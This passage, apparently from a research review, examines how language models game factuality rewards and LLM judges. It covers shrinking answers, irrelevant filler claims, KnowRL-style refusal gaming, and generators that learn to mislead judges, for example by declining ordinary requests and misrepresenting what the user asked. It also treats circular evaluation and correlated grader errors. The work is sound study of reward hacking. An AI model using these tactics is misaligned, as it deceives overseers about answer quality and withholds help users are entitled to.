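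Whether copying counts as gaming therefore depends on whether the copied text is useful to the reader. A relevant quotation can be the best possible answer, and a generator that learns to supply one has improved. Qwen3.5-9B did not improve in this way under plain GRPO, because its answers lost four fifths of their length and more than a third of their exact-match score. Pham and colleagues suggest that the plain faithfulness score already suits applications that prefer verbatim quotation, but in their Llama-3.1-8B run, training on that score almost eliminated copying and produced answers such as "A song was released." A developer who wants quotations would also have to reward their relevance to the question.

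## Training on the number or share of correct claims

A generator that answers from memory has no passages to copy, but developers can still train it on a claim-based measure of factual accuracy. FActScore, for example, checks claims against Wikipedia, and VeriScore checks them using web search. How the generator can game the reward depends on whether the reward is the share of correct claims or their number.

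### What a share and a count reward

Suppose a user asks for an introduction to the Eiffel Tower, and the answer makes ten claims, seven of them correct. The table shows how some changes to the answer would affect each score.

| Change to the answer | Correct claims | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Delete the three false claims | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Keep only the height and the opening date | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
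| Add ten guesses, two of them right | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Add ten well-known facts about Paris | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 17 |

If a generator removes only the errors from an answer and leaves seven correct claims, the share of correct claims is 100%. The share is still 100% if the generator also removes five of the correct claims. Getting two claims right is much easier than getting seven right, so training on the share favours saying less. The number of correct claims never falls when the generator adds a claim, so training on the number encourages even wild guessing.

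The facts about Paris raise both scores. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are correct, adding one that has probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected share when

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{S}{T}.$$

If seven of an answer's ten claims are correct, adding a detail about the tower's construction that is 60% likely to be right lowers the expected share of correct claims, while adding "Paris is the capital of France" raises it. Neither the number nor the share of correct claims depends on whether the user wanted the information.

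### Shorter answers and irrelevant facts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with a variant of GRPO to make accurate claims. On FACTS Grounding, the share of correct claims from one of them, MiMo-7B, rose from 85.2% to 94.0%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4. Multiplying these figures gives about 12 correct claims per answer before training and 5 afterwards. The training rewarded only answers in which every claim was correct, which favours short answers even more than rewarding the share of correct claims does. A small penalty for uninformative answers didn't prevent the drop in correct claims.

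The researchers then added a reward for making as many claims as the original model. The answers grew longer, but the combined reward produced the lowest accuracy of all the rewards they compared on three long-form benchmarks.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for its share of correct claims, as measured by VeriScore. On two sets of long-form questions, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Its mathematics and coding scores hardly changed, so it had not become less capable in general. The researchers found that the reward encouraged irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements in place of informative detail.

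### A reward for accuracy, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered two problems when they optimised models for an automatic factuality score. Some models wrote much shorter answers. Another, asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

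They therefore designed a reward with separate terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J.$$

$J$ is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The researchers ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds and made the reward practical for GRPO.

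They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on its own most accurate answers and then with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of long-form questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Relevance has a weight of 0.1 in every reward that includes it.

| Reward | Share correct (%) | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
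|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding accuracy and detail but not relevance produced the highest share of correct claims and the second-highest number of them, but the lowest win rate as judged by GPT-4o. A developer who tracked only the two claim-based measures would have chosen this version. The researchers examined its answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both measures.

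Training on accuracy alone cut the total number of claims per answer from about 46 to 40, although the number of correct claims rose. The 1 in the denominator may have helped to prevent a larger cut. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also lowers the scores of short answers. An answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.50, while an answer consisting of ten correct claims scores 0.91.

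The detail term makes riskier claims worthwhile. Without it, adding a claim to the Eiffel Tower answer with seven correct claims out of ten raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 64% likely to be correct. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers this threshold to 56%. This fits the last row of the table, which has the most correct claims of any version and the most unsupported claims of any trained version.

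Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version rewarded for accuracy and relevance as their main model, so its 23% increase in correct claims came without any reward for detail. An earlier model trained with DPO had almost the same share of correct claims, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The researchers graded with different models in training and evaluation, but used VeriScore's method in both. They did not have people check the results, because of the cost.

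### An attempt to reproduce five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. FLAME and FactAlign learn from fixed or periodically refreshed sets of graded answers. KnowRL uses GRPO and gives some credit for refusing to answer. FAITH, by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), rewards correct short answers and takes into account whether the model seems to know the answer.

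The researchers first rebuilt each method as closely as they could in its original setting. None of the published results reproduced in full.

| Method | Result in the original setting |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Accuracy on biographies rose by 2.6 points over ordinary DPO (published: 5.6), but the win rate was 37.7% (published: 51.2%) |
| FactAlign | The released model improved by 2.7 points, but a retrained one got worse by 2.6 |
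| KnowRL | The released model's gain reproduced, but the model refused most questions |
| FactGRPO | The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, but the number of correct claims fell |
| FAITH | The average gain was 0.3 points (published, for a comparable version: 1.2) |

The KnowRL result shows how the share of correct answers can mislead when it leaves out refusals. On 500 short factual questions, the original model answered 449 and got nine right, an accuracy of 2.0%. The KnowRL model answered 35 and got two right, an accuracy of 5.7%. Its reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An attempt with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected reward of $3p - 1$, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

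For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods. They used VeriScore to grade answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 general requests for factual information, excluding a few that lacked a complete set of scores. Because VeriScore credits any claim that the evidence supports, they also had a language model filter out claims irrelevant to the request. The table shows the average percentage of correct claims before and after filtering.

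| Model | Biographies, before | Biographies, after | General requests, before | General requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

FAITH led on biographies only because its answers were very short. Its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 correct claims. It probably learned to write so little from the short answers it imitated before reinforcement learning, since its biographies were already three words long at that stage. On the general requests, most of its answers contained no claims and scored zero.

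None of the other methods produced a significantly higher share of correct claims than the original model, with or without the filter. FactGRPO made one small but significant gain on filtered biographies, raising VeriScore's combined measure of accuracy and quantity from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain was significant when the researchers expected 20 claims from a full answer, but not when they expected 23.

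On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy relative to the original model, and FAITH lost about 25. Both losses were already present before reinforcement learning.

### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues call a correct claim filler if it is irrelevant to the request. They found filler in about two fifths of the long-form responses from every method that gives long answers. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a response, because its accuracy term rewards every correct claim, relevant or not.

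One request was for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The accuracy term gave this answer 0.93. If the model had only admitted that it didn't know, its answer would have contained no verifiable claims and scored 0 on accuracy. The relevance term could have added at most 0.1, so the honest admission alone would have earned a much lower reward.

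The researchers left the relevance term out of the run that produced this example. They repeated the training with it and saw no measurable benefit. The judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, so the term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3.

The reward favours filler, but there is less evidence that training increased it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of a range that reached 46% for other methods. On the general requests, the filter removed a quarter of FactGRPO's correct claims and a fifth of the original model's, which suggests somewhat more filler after training.

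### How much of the gain survives filtering

The reproduction was too limited to show whether the published gain of 23 percentage points is real. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model in that time, so the filter had little gain to remove.

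A rough calculation suggests that part of the published gain in detail would remain after irrelevant claims were filtered out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported 23.5 correct claims per answer before training and 29.0 afterwards. If the filter removed a fifth of the first figure and a quarter of the second, as it did on the general requests, 18.8 and 21.8 would remain, and the increase would shrink from 23% to about 16%. If the filter still removed a fifth of the first figure, the increase would disappear only if more than 35% of the trained model's correct claims were irrelevant.

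The number of unsupported claims in the published results also halved, from 22.1 to 10.8. Adding filler can't reduce this number, but replacing risky claims with filler could.

The filter probably removes too many claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The choice of evidence matters even more. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered the share of correct claims by about 20 points for methods that give long answers. It also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

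### Discounting trivial and repeated claims

A claim can be relevant but uninformative. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. They scored the results with FActScore, first alone and then with their correction, CORE.

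| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4 | 5.4 |

CORE selects which claims to check. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and estimates how probable each claim is given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. For the Eiffel Tower, the claim "The tower has a height" might have a probability of 0.98 and therefore a weight of 0.02, while a claim giving the exact opening date might have a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 4.6.

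CORE then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. "It opened on 15 May 1889" and "It opened in 1889" can't both count, so rewording a fact doesn't raise the score.

The facts about immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer would pass this test, since they are specific and don't repeat each other. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow the weight to include a yes-or-no judgement of relevance. Their experiments used CORE to evaluate text written to exploit ordinary scores, so they don't show how it would perform as a training reward.

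Weighting all claims equally also lets a long answer score well despite a serious error. If an answer gives the wrong opening year for the Eiffel Tower and then 19 correct minor details, its share of correct claims is 0.95. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that when answers contain false key information, the share of correct claims starts low and rises as the answer gets longer.

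One remedy is to count only claims that help cover a list of points a good answer should contain. But a model can also game this list if coverage is all it is rewarded for. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way wrote longer answers with more errors and unnecessary content. On medical questions, its answers won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's.

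They combined coverage with the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each point on the list carries one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point adds no credit. A sentence that addresses no point on the list gets none. The win rate rose to 68.0%, with similar coverage. GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons, while a Qwen model had supplied the grades in training. The method needs a list for every training question. Its weakest part was judging necessity, because the candidate training graders agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary.

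## Optimising against a language model judge

Small checkers have known weaknesses, so a developer might hope that a larger, more capable judge would be too hard to game. The longest relevant training experiments are about general answer quality, and two others are about mathematics. The evidence on grounding is thinner, and most of it comes from systems that used a judge to filter sentences rather than to train a generator.

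### Training against judges of general quality

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues used a "gold" judge in the same role as the gold reward model of Gao and colleagues. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

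Some of the small judges learned to give a score directly, while others learned to reason first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The reasoning judges were then trained with GRPO, using a reward of $1 - (\hat{s} - s)^2/81$ for a score of $\hat{s}$ when the gold score was $s$. A judge that gave 7 instead of 9 still received a reward of 0.95. GRPO mainly stopped the judges from producing malformed or endless output.

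The researchers then trained three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, so if a judge gave a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, the reward was 8.4. The gold judge scored the generators on 1,000 new instructions. Early trials had produced manipulative answers, so the judges' prompt included a rule to mark such answers very low.

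Every generator trained against a non-reasoning judge gamed it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell steeply. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty or giving the judge a list of criteria for each instruction didn't prevent the fall either.

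The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The generators' gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The researchers then read about 100 answers from the Llama generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The answers declined ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote the prompt for the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, several times to target this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

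The same generator did well on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. It scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 85.6% without the benchmark's adjustment for style. The adjusted score put the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

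Training against a judge that compares two answers removed even that weakness. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. The Llama generator trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, just below o3's 86.8% on the latter. It also learned to mislead the judge, partly by misrepresenting what the user had asked for.

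A developer who checked this training with a stronger judge and a public benchmark would have considered it a success. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show how another developer's judge would have scored the answers. The generators based on Qwen models also did less well on the benchmark, and the published examples of misleading answers come from the Llama-based ones.

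### Similar agreement, different results

Before training any generator, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Gold score of generators trained against it |
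|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Gold scores | 87.8 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold reasoning and scores | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 85.1 | Never got high |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 86.0 | Never got high |
| 8B, reasoning | Medium-length gold reasoning and scores | 86.0 | Mixed |
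| 8B, reasoning | Short gold reasoning and scores | 79.9 | Worse than with medium-length reasoning |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but generators trained against it ended with far lower scores from the gold judge. Three of the judges scored about 86 on agreement, and training against them had three different outcomes. A developer choosing a judge by its agreement on ordinary answers could not have predicted this, because training moves the generator towards answers unlike the ones in the test.

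Learning from the gold judge's reasoning was the deciding factor. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for supervising a judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. A likely explanation is that a judge trained only on scores can predict them from any feature that accompanies good scores in ordinary answers. A judge that imitates the reasoning has to work through similar checks, so it is more likely to reach the gold judge's verdict on an unfamiliar answer.

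A small judge trained to imitate the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is more likely to repeat its mistakes. This would explain why generators trained against the imitators found answers that misled gpt-oss-120b, which they had never trained against. If so, the rising gold scores show that the small judges copied the gold judge closely, but are little evidence of whether the answers improved.

Reasoning alone didn't stop generators from gaming the judge. Generators trained against an ordinary Qwen3-4B, which was asked to reason but not trained on gold judgments, soon received high scores from it, but their gold scores barely improved. Generators trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined, though less than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. The length of the reasoning also mattered. The best 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens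 before scoring, the medium version 200 and the short version 43. The short version also had fewer training examples, which may partly explain its poor result.

### Judges of mathematical answers

In mathematics a program can check the final answer, so measuring true quality doesn't require another judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 generators on school-level word problems. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results on held-out problems before training and after 150 steps, for the three judges from the Qwen2.5 series.

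| Generator | Judge | Accuracy | Share the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |

Training against larger judges did less damage, but even the largest judge accepted more answers while the generator got no more of them right. Across all 12 pairings of judge and generator, average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 during training.

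Wang repeated the training but replaced the judge with a reward for correct answers. The larger generator gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge caused that model's earlier lack of progress. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved in so short a run under any reward.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the generator correctly wrote the sum 5 + 8 + 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A developer looking for strange text would miss this kind of failure. A grounding judge has an easier task in one respect, because it is given the passages and doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

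In Wang's results, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better guide to how far the gaming went than the gap in capability between generator and judge. The results don't fit well with the theory that gaming gets worse as the generator becomes more capable relative to the judge. The gap in capability was larger between the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller generator than between the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger generator, yet gaming took hold 3.5 times sooner in the first pairing. However, 12 pairings are too few to rule that theory out.

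A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of mathematical answers, one fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, against 93.3% for the other. On hard problems, generators learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three training runs, but the other judge in only one of three.

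The explanation is that a flaw can be reinforced only if the generator produces the answers that trigger it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded worthless answers of one kind is

$$256 \times p \times f,$$

where $p$ is how often the generator writes that kind of answer and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time but the generator writes it once in 10,000 answers, the result is 0.02 per step. If the judge accepts another kind 60% of the time and it makes up 2% of answers, the result is 3.1. In all 12 of the main runs in which gaming took hold, the flaw that the generator exploited first had the highest value of this product. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

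Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the generator's training data, because the generator almost never wrote them on its own. When they didn't plant any, no gaming appeared within 300 steps. Their result therefore helps predict which known flaw a generator will exploit, but a longer run might still reveal a flaw that nobody had listed.

### Judges of grounding as a training reward

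Two studies have trained generators using language models to judge grounding, but neither optimised against the judge as hard as Liu and colleagues did. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a reward that depends partly on whether a model's reasoning is consistent and supported by the retrieved documents. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes several yes-or-no checks, which are averaged for the reward. The reported faithfulness score instead uses the judge's single overall verdict.

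The researchers chose a judge separate from the Qwen2.5 generators and compared its verdicts with human ones. This prevents a generator from grading itself, but the faithfulness score still comes from the same judge that supplied the reward. If a generator learned to write reasoning that this judge overrates, both the overall verdict and the results of the individual checks could improve.

*Beyond Correctness* took more care over this. Its reward model learned from the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and part of the evaluation used a newer model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as a separate judge. The researchers also compared the reward model with human labels on 100 samples. It matched them 91% of the time, more often than either Claude model did. With 100 samples the margin of error is about six points, so the reward model may not be better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agreement figures in Liu and colleagues'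 experiments are also a reason not to treat such a match as proof that the reward will stay reliable in training.

### Filtering with the evaluator's own checks

An evaluation is circular if it uses the same judge that the developer used to filter the system's sentences. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that such an evaluation is invalid however good the model is, and compares it to a schoolchild grading their own essays.

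A circular score can be useless even when the filter works. Suppose two generators each write 100 sentences with citations. The citations support 60 of generator A's sentences and 20 of generator B's. The judge passes every supported sentence and wrongly passes a quarter of the unsupported ones.

| | Judge's score before filtering | True share before | Sentences kept | Judge's score after filtering | True share after |
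|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Generator B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Filtering raises the share of correct citations in both sets, as it does whenever the judge passes supported sentences more often than unsupported ones. But the judge now gives both generators a perfect score, even though half of B's remaining citations are wrong. The score no longer distinguishes the generators or shows how much either has improved.

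*Insider Knowledge* tests this with CRUCIBLE, a RAG system that writes reports with citations. CRUCIBLE drafts its own list of nuggets from the retrieved documents. For each nugget, it looks for supporting passages, condenses each passage into one sentence and keeps the sentences with the highest confidence. It runs on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model AutoARGUE uses to grade the reports.

The researchers then added AutoARGUE's checks to CRUCIBLE and discarded any sentence that failed. One version checked whether the citation supported the sentence. The other two checked whether the sentence, or the passage behind it, covered a nugget on CRUCIBLE's own list. The table gives the scores for 19 report requests at three report lengths.

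| Filter | Citation support: short | Medium | Long | Nugget density: short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.448 | 0.124 | 0.030 |
| Citation support | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.929 | 0.460 | 0.126 | 0.033 |
| Nugget in sentence | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.926 | 0.461 | 0.129 | 0.036 |
| Nugget in passage | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.941 | 0.457 | 0.131 | 0.051 |

Citation support rose most in long reports, which had more weak sentences to remove. The nugget filters raised it about as much as the citation filter did, which suggests that all three removed many of the same sentences.

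Giving CRUCIBLE the handwritten list of nuggets that AutoARGUE used for scoring had a much larger effect. Nugget recall rose by 42% to 65%, depending on the version, and the share of sentences containing a nugget rose by 21% to 25%. Citation support did not improve, since the list contains nothing about citations. No real system would have the exact list, but one that drafts its own nuggets can match part of it. For example, CRUCIBLE independently generated a question that was also on the handwritten list, about how much a court had ordered the chemical company Bayer to pay one plaintiff.

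A bug left the instructions out of CRUCIBLE's extraction prompt in these runs. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covers short reports written with the full prompt, first without filters and then with checks on citations and nuggets.

| Measure | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | 0.595 | 0.932 |
| Nugget density | 0.392 | 0.495 |
| Relevant sentences | 0.805 | 0.826 |
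| Nugget recall | 0.584 | 0.562 |

Citation support rose far more than any other measure, while nugget recall fell slightly. The researchers examined some of the reports and concluded that the original citations hadn't been wrong and that the filter had favoured sentences whose support was spelled out in the passage. If so, the initial score of 0.595 was low partly because the judge missed valid support, and the rise to 0.932 greatly overstates the improvement in accuracy. The researchers say that the near-perfect score may be due to circularity.

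### What people checked

People wrote the nuggets for the CRUCIBLE experiments, but Llama 3.3 70B produced all the scores in both tables. *Insider Knowledge* includes only one direct human comparison, between a report from the basic system and a report on the same topic from a version modified to use both the filters and the evaluation's nuggets. The researchers disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts, and one of them found the citations more faithful in the report from the modified version.

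CRUCIBLE also took part in the 2025 round of TREC, an annual set of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, Dietz, Li and colleagues report results from one task in which human assessors checked the citations and another in which AutoARGUE did. Every version in the first table below filtered out unsupported citations.

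| Version, with human assessors | Citation score |
|---|---|
| Given questions and expected answers, citation filter only | 0.585 |
| Given questions and expected answers, citation and nugget filters | 0.686 |
| Given questions only, citation and nugget filters | 0.798 |

On the task that AutoARGUE graded, four versions that varied the same two features scored 0.912, 0.922, 0.921 and 0.925. These scores differ by at most 0.013, while people had found such designs to differ by as much as 0.21. The two tasks used different requests and documents, so the comparison isn't direct, but we would expect this pattern from the calculation with generators A and B.

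AutoARGUE gave a version of CRUCIBLE without any filter a score of 0.778. The human assessors didn't check the citations of any unfiltered version, so it is unknown whether they would have judged the citations to be better with the filter.

### The UMBRELA result

Human judgments do exist for the earlier question of whether retrieved passages are relevant to a query, rather than whether they support an answer. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents an open-source tool of the same name that prompts a language model, GPT-4o by default, to grade the relevance of passages. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), Upadhyay and colleagues used the tool to rank 75 retrieval systems from TREC 2024 and compared the ranking with one based on human judgments. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual assessment, although the human assessors appeared to apply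 stricter criteria.

Their main evidence was a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.89 between the rankings. This statistic is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.89 means that they disagree on about one pair in 18.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, asked what would happen if every system used UMBRELA. They reordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades and compared the rankings again.

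| Systems compared | $\tau$ with people, original systems | $\tau$ with people, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The fall from 0.89 to 0.63 somewhat overstates the effect, because the higher figure includes the 15 weakest systems, which are easy to rank. For the top 60, the fall is from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor before re-ranking. After re-ranking, $\tau$ was 0.38 for the top ten and −0.40 for the top five, so UMBRELA's order for the top five was closer to the reverse of the human order.

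The scores also became misleading. Twelve re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant passages all come first. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments. Those human scores are close together and based on only 27 queries, so chance could explain some of the disagreement about the systems' order, but not a gap of more than 0.2 in the scores.

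### When building in a judge helps

The same experiment also provides the best argument for using a judge inside a system, because re-ranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' results according to people. Clarke and Dietz also describe a TREC entry that used a language model to reorder a standard baseline's results, which moved it from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking. A developer who avoided the judge to keep the evaluation independent would have given users worse results.

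Gains of this kind aren't guaranteed. Another entry from the same team combined 15 retrieval runs and sorted the results by language model judgments, with the stated aim of subverting automatic evaluation. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human judgment. The two entries used similar techniques, and only the human judgments showed which one deserved its high rank.

Filtering is also safer than training in one respect, because a filter can only choose among sentences that an unchanged generator has written. The manipulative answers that Liu and colleagues found after hundreds of training steps are therefore unlikely to be among the candidates. The main drawback is lower coverage, as in the small fall in CRUCIBLE's nugget recall. *Insider Knowledge* recommends adopting a filter when people confirm the improvement and changing the evaluation when they don't.

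Once a system includes the judge, evaluating it requires something from outside the system. Dietz proposes that people decide which facts an answer must include and that the model only looks for those facts in each answer. When the model suggests facts for people to approve, they tend to accept even wrong suggestions. In her prototype, people therefore highlight text or write notes first, and the model only tidies the wording. The paper describes the tool but doesn't test whether its scores are more accurate.

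Such a list works only while it stays secret, as the jump in CRUCIBLE's nugget recall shows. *Insider Knowledge* recommends platforms where developers submit a system and never see the evaluation data. A secret list also doesn't help with grounding. AutoARGUE already used nuggets written by people, but the model still judged whether each citation supported its sentence, and CRUCIBLE's filter had already optimised for that judgement.

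## Whether graders from the same model family share weaknesses

Developers who can't pay people to check every training run usually add a second grader. The second grader helps only if it fails the bad answers that the first one passes, so researchers often recommend choosing it from a different model family.

That advice rests on three claims: that graders from one family make mistakes on the same answers, that a grader favours answers by generators from its own family, and that tricks a generator learns against one grader also work on others in the family. Any of these can be true without the others. Two graders that pass the sentence about 1930 share an error, but they aren't favouring their own family if they would pass it from any generator. Graders can also give the same verdict on nearly all ordinary answers but different verdicts on the odd ones that optimisation produces.

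The word "family" covers several kinds of shared origin.

| What two graders share | Example |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | A language model and a vision-language model that its developer built on top of it |
| Base model | Two checkers fine-tuned from the same released weights |
| Developer | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
| Training labels | Two judges that both learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores |

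Graders built on the same base model share its pretraining run. Graders from the same developer probably share some data and methods, but outsiders rarely know how much. Training labels can also link otherwise unrelated graders. For example, the small judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained were Alibaba models that learned from an OpenAI model's labels.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of answers, so a unanimous verdict is very reliable. If they are all wrong about the same answers, that figure rises to 10%, so the second and third judges add nothing.

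Real judges fall somewhere in between. The correlation between two judges' errors, $\phi$, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide. If each judge errs with probability $p$, then the probability that the second judge errs on an answer the first got wrong is

$$p + \phi(1-p).$$

| Correlation | Second judge also wrong when the first is | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
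| 0.39 | 45% | At most 4.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

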